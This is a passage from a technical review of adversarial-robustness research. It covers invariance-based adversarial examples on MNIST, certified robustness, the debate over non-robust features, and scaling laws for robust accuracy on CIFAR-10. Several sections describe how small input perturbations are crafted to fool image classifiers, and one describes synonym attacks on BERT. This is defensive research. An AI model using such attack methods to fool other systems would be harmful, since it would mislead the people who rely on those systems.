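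### Smaller training radii

In a fairer comparison, Tramèr and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' architecture throughout and varied only the L∞ training radius, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less often the networks agreed with people on the relabelled L∞ images. A second series of networks, trained against changes of limited L1 size as a stand-in for L0, showed the same trend on the L0 images.

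In these series, even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended networks did. This counts against the most obvious objection to the study, that radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for MNIST and a smaller one would avoid the problem.

The cost also reached further than the benefit. Standard robust accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell away sharply outside the training radius:

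| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against changes of 0.3, but it was more likely than an undefended network to keep its original answer when a change of 0.3 or more had turned the digit into another one.

The objection is partly right. The relabelled images were 0.3 or 0.4 from their originals, well outside the ball for a network trained at 0.1, and the study did not show that an MNIST digit can change class within 0.1. At that radius the standard score may be entirely correct about the images it covers, and in that sense a smaller radius does repair the test. But a smaller radius doesn't stop training from making the network worse on images further out, which the test doesn't cover.

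### A valid proof about the old labels

The study's most striking case involves a certified model. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trained MNIST classifiers together with proofs of their robustness. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, its best model has a verified error of 12.06%. For the other 87.94% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move the model's answer away from the original image's correct class.

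The proof replaces every pixel with a range. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and two pixels have values p = 0.2 and q = 0.9. Then p can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and q from 0.8 to 1.0. If the first unit in the network computes 2p − q, its value must lie between 2 × 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.8 and 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2. The next layer takes these limits as its input range, and the process repeats through the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the network gives the same answer for every image in the ball. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method treats the units as though they varied independently. It can therefore fail to prove that the answer stays the same across the ball even when it does, but any proof it produces is valid.

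Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those whose human label had stayed the same. The model gave the original test label for 96% of them but agreed with the evaluators on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%.

The certified model behaves almost exactly like a model that always keeps the original label. People gave new labels to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its label would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The paper describes the 12% as no better than chance. Guessing among ten digits would give a similar figure, 10%, but the model was not guessing.

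The proof is correct, but the "correct class" in its final comparison is the label of the unaltered test image. The calculation never uses the label a human would give the altered image. If someone can redraw a certified digit as a different digit within a distance of 0.4, the certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify the redrawn version. It is therefore a mistake to read 87% as the share of digits on which the model is safe from every change of that size.

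These results all concern MNIST, whose thin strokes on an empty background are unusually easy to redraw. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was then the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. Its digits are also uniform, which helps models with such robustness keep a high test score. The team suspected that some CIFAR-10 models were already too invariant as well, but had no human study of their own to support this.

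### Later tests

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the central comparison with a small MNIST network of the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues'. They tested it on 100 handmade images from the earlier study. With ordinary training, the network agreed with the human labels on 80.0% of the images. After adversarial training at 0.3, its robust accuracy rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with the human labels fell to 57.9%. The agreement figures cover the whole handmade set, so they are not comparable with those for relabelled images alone. The replication confirms the effect of training in a second group's network, but it adds no evidence about how often digits can change class, because the test images and their labels came from the original team.

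Rauter and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding relabelled digits to the training data. They generated 500 images with the earlier automated attack and asked ten people to label them, because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. An ordinary network retrained on the algorithm's labels dropped from 99.9% to 7.9% accuracy on unaltered digits. When they used the human labels and mixed these images with standard adversarial examples throughout training, they reached 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement with people. Each figure is lower than training for that goal alone achieved. The balance may improve with more data, since 500 images is very few and the results varied widely during training, reaching 87% and 76% at one point.

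In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make small changes that move an image into a different true class. Robust classifiers did very poorly on the altered images and became increasingly invariant to such changes. They were also less accurate and less confident on unaltered training images that lay close to an altered version of another class. The argument about ε* predicts this, because a fixed radius is most likely to be too large for those images.

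The same pattern appears in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained the language model BERT to ignore synonym swaps when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the share of antonym swaps that wrongly left the model's answer unchanged rose from 56% to 63%. The antonym figures are approximate because not every antonym changes the correct answer.

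Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided the need for human labels. They studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer before and after every change. All the networks they tested kept giving their old answer after the best answer had changed, and this accounted for a considerable part of what the usual test counted as robustness.

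## What a narrow training set leaves a model free to learn

An adversarially trained MNIST network can classify nearly every ordinary test digit correctly, yet still classify a 3 as a 3 after someone has redrawn it as a 5. This mistake doesn't raise the training loss or lower the usual test score, because neither the training set nor the test set contains the redrawn digit with its new label. Training lowers a loss computed on labelled images, so the network can learn any pattern that separates the classes in those images. Its output on images unlike them depends on which pattern it learned.

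### Why more digits might not help

A very large training set can still be narrow. The digits in MNIST are all centred and straightened, and almost every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the altered images they made. A billion more scans cleaned in the same way would add more ways of writing a neat 3, but perhaps never a half-faded 3 with a new stroke across it.

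Narrow coverage also lets a network meet the training requirement at a large radius. No network can meet it if the balls around two training digits of different classes overlap, but the distances Goodfellow measured suggest that there are no such overlaps in MNIST at the customary radius of 0.3. Adding a single redrawn digit 0.3 from its original to the training set, with the label people gave it, would create one.

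This explains how a network can fit the training digits, but Zhang and colleagues' certified network also keeps its answers on test digits when they are changed within a radius of 0.4. Some pattern must therefore predict the class of unseen MNIST digits and remain after changes that alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. A non-robust feature also predicts the class, but a tiny change to the image can make it indicate the wrong one.

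### One real feature and many accidental ones

To study both kinds of feature exactly, Tramèr and colleagues devised an artificial problem with two classes. Each input is a list of d + 2 numbers. A coin toss sets a hidden value z to +1 or −1, and the numbers follow from it:

- x₁ is z/2. Its sign is the true class, so it stands in for the human label.
- x₂ is either +1 or −1, and equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
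- Each of the remaining d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k sets how varied the inputs are. A large k represents the full range of real-world inputs, where every feature except x₁ is almost unrelated to the class. A value just above 1 represents a cleaned dataset. Removing unusual inputs reduces the variation in the incidental features, which strengthens their accidental link with the class. The table shows how often the sign of each feature matches the true class for d = 10,000.

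| Feature | Wide world (k = 100) | Cleaned data (k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| One of the weak features | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Sum of all 10,000 weak features | 54% | 83% |

A rule that looks only at the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of about 95.5% on the cleaned data, even at an L∞ radius of 0.99, because x₂ is always +1 or −1 and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. But x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero. If an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, subtracting 0.6 from both gives −0.1 and 0.4, which changes the true class but not the rule's answer. At radius 0.99 an attacker can do this to every input that the rule classifies correctly, and the standard test still counts the rule as correct on all of them.

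A rule that uses the sign of x₁ matches the definition of the class exactly, but it scores 0% in the same test because the attacker can always reverse that sign. Robustness training at a radius of 0.99 therefore favours the accidental feature, x₂, over the real one. At a radius of 0.4, training gives x₂ no such advantage, because no allowed change can reverse the sign of x₁, and x₁ predicts the class better. In the wide world, the x₂ rule is barely better than chance.

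The weak features have the opposite fault. Each is nearly useless alone, but the sum of 10,000 of them predicts the class 83% of the time in the cleaned data. On average, each one leans toward the correct class by only 0.01, so moving each by 0.02 in the other direction reverses the lean and cuts the sum's accuracy to 17%. The same change would move x₁ only from 0.5 to 0.48, so the true class stays the same. The change needed is 2/√d, which shrinks as the number of weak features, d, grows.

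Tramèr and colleagues argue that the most accurate classifier for the cleaned data will rely partly on these weak features, because they assume a small share of the labels are wrong. But in their setup x₁ reveals the true class exactly, even for a mislabelled input, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone and isn't sensitive to tiny changes. The weak features are worth using only if x₁ is hard to learn, an alternative they mention in a footnote. This is a reasonable assumption for photographs, since no single number in a picture gives the object's class. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on it.

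For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a counterpart to x₂. In handwriting generally, this count should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, because a 1 in thick marker can contain more ink than an 8 in fine pencil. In MNIST, though, it predicts the 8s fairly well, and L∞ changes of up to 0.4 have little effect on it, since most pixels are too close to 0 or 1 to cross the midpoint. The paper gives no accuracy for this feature and doesn't show that robust networks use it, so the count is an example of what an overly robust feature could be, and may not be what causes the certified network's errors.

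### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

There is much more direct evidence that real photographs contain non-robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

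E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can stop it from doing so. Ordinary training depends only on how well a feature predicts the label, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

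To find out whether such patterns matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original dataset.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly, by projected gradient descent, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
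5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Images could be changed by an L2 distance of up to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. To a person, an image in the new training set might look like a normal photograph of a dog but have the label "horse". In one version of the set, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so all the images of one class received the same wrong label.

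| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more striking because everything people can see in those training images points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned only the visible content would put each test image in the next class and get almost all of them wrong. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the 43.7% accuracy must come largely from something in the small changes to the training images.

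In a second experiment, the team tried to filter the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer as a chosen training image did. They then gave the adjusted image the chosen image's label. An ordinary network trained on these images had 85.4% accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0% robust accuracy, as did training on images made the same way with an ordinary network. Changing only the data therefore produced some robustness, but much less than the 70.9% from adversarial training.

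Later work has weakened this second result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured robustness at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training reached 61.6%, but ordinary training on the filtered images reached only 2.0%. They found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

### What the replies changed

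The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the study, with the original team's answers, as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, repeated the relabelling experiment and got the same kind of result, but they disagreed with the original team about what it means.

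The attack may leave faint traces of ordinary, robust features in each image. When the labels are random, even a faint trace of the target class would help a new network. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear model on ten provably robust features. With the random-target images, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so leakage explains at least part of that result. Goh compares this figure with 88%, which appears to be the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more serious. With the next-class images, the same model reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no sign of leakage there.

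In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the altered pixels were necessary. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels and unaltered pixels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. If the first network tends to label pictures with green backgrounds as frogs, a second network can learn the link between green and frogs from those errors, and that link is often right.

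Ilyas and colleagues accept this account but regard it as support for their own, because a new network can learn something useful from the first one's mistakes only if the patterns behind them also predict the class of ordinary images. They cite as evidence Nakkiran's experiment, in which a new network learned almost nothing useful from another network's mistakes.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that changes one network's answer while ten similar networks still answer correctly. These images changed a newly trained network's answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard projected gradient descent at the same L∞ radius of 8/255. He then trained another network on the images, labelling each as the class after its true one. That network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test images and 75.9% when he shifted the test labels the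 same way, so it had learned the visible content, as a person would have. These adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs, rather than patterns in the data.

Nakkiran's figures for the standard attack also qualify Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks trained on next-class images followed the non-robust features more than the visible ones. In his version with L2 changes, the non-robust features had slightly more influence, 33.2% to 27.3%. With L∞ changes, the visible content had more, 40.4% to 23.7%. Non-robust features are clearly learnable, but how much a network relies on them seems to depend on the kind of changes the attack makes.

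Nakkiran also gives an example in which the fault comes from the training process rather than from a fragile pattern in the data. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can withstand L∞ changes of 0.9. But when a network was trained on 10,000 such images until it had memorised even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. A larger sample should help here, because this one is small enough to memorise, but it wouldn't help with a pattern that holds throughout a cleaned dataset.

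In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team argue that removing bugs won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because a network without bugs would still learn fragile patterns that predict the class. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause.

Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They train four more copies of a network from different random starting points and check whether an adversarial image also changes the copies' output. If it does, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data, and if their output hardly changes, it has probably found a bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of weak attacks relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly used non-robust features. For an adversarially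 trained network, attacks could not manipulate predictive features much until the radius reached about 32/255.

A perturbation of 32/255 is four times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of this size visibly moved images from one class towards another. Some of the attacks counted as successful may therefore have changed which object the image shows. Crawford and colleagues' measure can't detect this, because it compares networks only with other networks.

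### Whether people could use these features too

A feature can be meaningful and still meet the definition of non-robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a sensible feature would qualify if it were mixed with enough useless, fragile noise. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but say that it can't explain their next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the noise and the new network would learn to associate the sensible part with the wrong label.

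*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. An attacker could alter such a part without changing the rest of the animal. If so, networks may differ from people less in the evidence they use than in how much weight they put on small pieces of it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features capture much about the images. They reasoned that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels, so they tested features using methods that learn from images without labels. One was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They trained it on images containing only one type of feature, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal responses. The table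 gives the accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as a percentage of the same method's accuracy with the original images.

| Features in the training images | Training with labels | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Non-robust | 64.5% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their comparison isn't entirely neutral, because they extracted both types of feature from classifiers trained with labels, and this may have discarded patterns that suit other training methods. But the robust features remained useful with other methods, even though they came from the same kind of classifier. The result fits the view that training on labels alone encourages a network to learn patterns that are useful for predicting those labels and little else.

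### When one pixel gives the answer away

Learning an accidental pattern would do less harm if the network also used the real one. Jacobsen and colleagues explain why the usual loss often doesn't make a network use both. Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Once one pattern brings p close to 1 on the training images, learning a second can barely lower the loss.

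Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They built a network that discards nothing, so that its output determines the original image exactly. Part of the output, s, consists of the class scores, and the rest, n, plays no part in the decision. The information that the image x carries about its label y then splits into two terms:

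I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The second term is the information n adds about the label once s is known. With ten equally common classes, a label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If s predicts every training label, the first term is 3.3 bits and the second is zero. Training can't increase the total any further, even if n also contains enough evidence to identify the class by itself. Jacobsen and colleagues found a case of this, in which a separate classifier that saw only n was more accurate than the network's own class scores.

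They demonstrated the problem with a dataset called shiftMNIST. In one version, each training digit has an extra pixel at the edge of the image whose position indicates the class, and the test digits don't have this pixel. In another version, each class of digit has its own type of background texture during training, but the textures are random in the test. The table shows the error rates on these test images for three networks that had made almost no errors in training.

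| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, revised loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Without the pixel, the digits were as clear as in ordinary MNIST, but the ResNet still got nearly three quarters of them wrong. Few real datasets contain a cue that reveals the label so perfectly, so these error rates show what can happen under this loss, not what usually happens.

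The revised loss in the last row adds a second classifier, trained to predict the class from n. The main network is trained to make this impossible, which pushes all the evidence about the class into s. The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the revised loss with the ResNet. Within the same architecture, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee, which holds only if altering the test images adds no new evidence about the class to n, and if n and s together reveal nothing that they don't reveal separately.

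The revised loss makes the network use more of the available evidence, but it doesn't favor the right evidence. The giveaway pixel predicts the class as well as the digit's shape does, so both end up in s. This may be why many errors remain. In the two-class problem of Tramèr and colleagues, the same loss would not favor x₁ over x₂ when they point to different classes.

### What a norm constraint adds

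Training for Lp robustness rules out some fragile patterns. In the two-class problem, a rule based on the 10,000 weak features fails at a radius of 0.1, but a rule based on x₁ and one based on x₂ both still work. Above 0.5, only the rule based on x₂ works. Which of the remaining patterns a model learns depends on the radius and the data.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect for a simple case, two classes with normal distributions that differ only in their means. The best ordinary classifier multiplies each feature by the difference between the class means divided by the feature's variance, so features that vary little get a large weight. Training against L2 changes makes the classifier act as if each variance v were larger:

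v′ = v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

Here c is a constant that grows with the radius. If c = 0.1 and two features have variances of 0.01 and 1, the first variance rises to 0.137 and the second to 1.19. The weight of the first feature therefore falls to 7% of its earlier value, and the weight of the second falls to 84%. The formula is the same whether or not people rely on the first feature to recognise the object.

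Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption made in advance about which features a classifier should use. Here the assumption is that L2 distance measures how different two inputs are. Where that is wrong, as it is for a moved digit and a redrawn one, training builds the error into the classifier.

### Rotations and shifts

Augmentation imposes a different assumption by adding altered copies of the training images with their labels unchanged, so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. This can solve the two-class problem if someone who knows that only x₁ matters replaces all the other features with random values. Then x₂ no longer predicts the class, and a robust rule based on it scores no better than chance.

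Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST, at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. For each training digit they made ten copies with small random rotations and shifts, attacked each copy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and trained on the most damaging result. The procedure resembles their method for finding images that change class. They expected high robust accuracy to be harder to reach at large radii, because the network would more often have to give images labels that people consider wrong.

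Training became harder as the radius grew. A lower score can be a good sign here, since it suggests that the training images had begun to reveal the conflict between labels. But some of the difficulty may have had another cause, because training at a radius of 0.25 or more converged only after a period at a smaller radius.

The better evidence comes from the digits that people relabelled at a radius of 0.4. Networks trained with rotations and shifts as well as L∞ changes agreed with people on these digits more often than networks trained on L∞ changes alone. But when trained at large radii, they still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

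Standard augmentation doesn't remove non-robust features either. Crawford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, then attacked it at an L∞ radius of 16/255. When they applied the same random changes to the adversarial images, 95.1% kept the wrong class the attacker had chosen. But when they used Nakkiran's method to make adversarial images that fool only one network, 85.7% went back to the correct class. Training with an augmentation discourages only the patterns that the augmentation disturbs, and many non-robust features survive flips and crops as well as real objects do.

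### Where the right invariances come from

Researchers have to decide which changes to an image preserve its class, and the answer depends on the task. A digit rotated by 20 degrees is usually still the same digit, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. Mirroring an image of a dog doesn't change its class, but a mirrored 2 is not a proper 2. For ten digits, a researcher can write down a few safe rules. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, nobody has a complete list, which would have to cover pose, lighting, background and the variation within each class.

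Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will need "human priors" explicitly built into training, but they don't say how to obtain them. People can supply some of this knowledge by labelling altered images, as Rauter and colleagues did with 500 digits, or by collecting images in which the accidental pattern and the real one indicate different classes. In the two-class problem, x₂ contradicts the true class in about 455 of every 10,000 cleaned inputs, compared with 4,950 in the wide world, and drawing more cleaned inputs doesn't change that share.

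## CIFAR-10 and how far more data raises robustness

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a lot since 2018, and much of the rise has come with larger training sets. More images of the same kind can make a network less sensitive to small changes, but they can't remove an accidental pattern that all of them share.

### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a classifier can need far more examples to be robust than to be accurate. In their main model, each input x is a list of d numbers, and its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The vector θ, which the learner doesn't know, has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size.

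A single labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner computes w = y·x from that example and assigns a new input to class +1 if its inner product with w is positive. With high probability, this rule misclassifies at most 1% of inputs.

Robustness to L∞ changes takes more examples. Averaging y·x over n examples brings the robust error down to 1% once n reaches c·ε²·√d, for radii ε from d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4. If n is below c′·ε²·√d / log d, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than chance under attack. Because c and c′ are unspecified constants, the theorems show how the number of examples grows with d, but not how many images a real dataset needs. Raising d from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of an ImageNet photograph multiplies c·ε²·√d by seven, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one example.

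Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. Little can be learned about any single entry from one example, because the noise is five times the signal, but the signal adds up over 10,000 entries. The score of a new input, counted as positive when it favours the true class, averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the rule is almost never wrong. An attacker who can move every number by 0.25 pushes each one against the sign of the matching entry of w. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the sizes of those entries. That sum is about 40,700, mostly from noise, so the score drops by about 10,200 and roughly half of the inputs end up in the wrong class. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the rule is almost always right again.

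In this example the two class centres are 2 apart in every entry, so the attack moves an input by only an eighth of that distance. The theory assumes that the attacked input keeps its class, so it explains how more data can reduce sensitivity-based errors but doesn't cover invariance-based ones.

Schmidt and colleagues also found an exception when every number in the input is exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier still needs many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two values needs only one, because the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The researchers suggest this is why robustness came easily on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding layer to an ordinary MNIST network gave it close to the best robustness then known at a radius of 0.1. In Jacobsen's example, the same kind of rounding deletes faint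 strokes that people can read, so some of this robustness may come from ignoring part of the digit.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such shortcut. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10, it learned to classify almost every training image correctly even under attack. It classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. A network trained the same way on MNIST had only a small gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The theory would predict the larger CIFAR-10 gap if the dataset is big enough for accuracy on unaltered images but too small for robustness.

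### Extra photographs and generated ones

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers first added pictures from other sources, then pictures from generators that imitate the dataset and can produce as many labelled examples as needed. Croce and colleagues' published list of models includes four networks that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture and were tested at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

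| Year | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 and extra images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 70.69% |

The two 2020 networks come from the same paper and provide the fairest comparison, with a gain of almost nine points. Changes in the training method may also have contributed to the later networks' scores. The late-2020 edition of RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' original method at 44.04%, with a smaller network and no extra data.

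Generated images add many examples but little variety, since a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 well should also reproduce its accidental patterns. Robustness inside the ball also doesn't always carry over to changes outside it. Croce and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while a network trained with extra images, whose robust accuracy is 59.53%, managed only 31.1%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that test.

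### A formula for the returns

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a standard network. Lower is better, and 0 means the statistics are identical. The seven settings had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

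They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID, written here as F:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a minimum loss, which is higher when the images are poorer. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss L into accuracy as accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. The two formulas give the following predictions.

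| Network and data | FID | Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million weights, 100 million images | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 316 million weights, 1 billion images | 1.65 | 0.69 | 74% |
| Both unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Both unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

Training on ten times as many images raises robustness by about three points. Bartoldson and colleagues report a plateau near 90%, shown in the last row, but reaching it requires a perfect image generator. With the best images they had, the same scaling law levels off at about 84%.

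The 90% figure is also a long extrapolation, since the best network they trained is still 16 points short of it. A second formula, fitted to the same kind of data, has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the straight line converts to an accuracy of about 87%. The line closely fits the networks they trained, but it can't hold all the way down, because it predicts 126% accuracy at zero loss. If the trend continues at all, a limit somewhere between the mid-80s and the low 90s seems reasonable.

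The scaling law was more reliable for short extrapolations. According to it, earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, using as much computation as the previous leader, which had 267 million weights. The smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the previous leader. Their largest network, with 366 million weights and trained on 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.71%, which they round to 74%. That network was still first on RobustBench in spring 2026.

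Raising robustness much further by scale alone looks impractical. One step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, because the attack has to run first. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

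### What people saw in the images that fooled the network

The floor in the scaling law could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong after AutoAttack altered them. Three team members classified every altered image, marking their confidence as low or high, and then classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, also classified the altered images.

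An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The rest were invalid, either "deceptive" (most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network) or "ambiguous" (no object was clear).

| Result for the attacked image | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
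| Network wrong, image ambiguous | About 443 |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | About 284 |

The network gave the same answer as most of the people on the 284 deceptive images, so it may have been right by human standards. The leaderboard counts them as errors. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people would score 96.46% on the same reduced set. AutoAttack tailors its changes to each network, so another network would need its own check for invalid images.

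Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people level off near 90% by assuming that their three viewers would have correctly labelled the 7,371 images they were not shown. The viewers gave the original label for about 64% of the other 2,629 images on average, which brings the overall figure to 90.46%. If people misread 3% of the unseen images, the figure would be about 88%.

The attack accounts for only part of the shortfall. The viewers' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions, so they must have got about 11% of those wrong. The pictures were difficult to begin with, which accounts for about three of the missing nine and a half points, and the attack accounts for the rest.

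GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly, a much lower share than people did. This figure doesn't measure GPT-4's robust accuracy, because nobody designed the changes to fool that model.

### What a score above 90% would mean

Suppose an attack changes the class people see in 10% of the test images. A model that always agrees with people then scores 90%, because it gives the original label only for the other images. Any higher score requires giving the original label for some images in which people now see a different class. A model that scores 95%, for example, must do this for at least half of the changed images, so it disagrees with people on at least 5% of the test.

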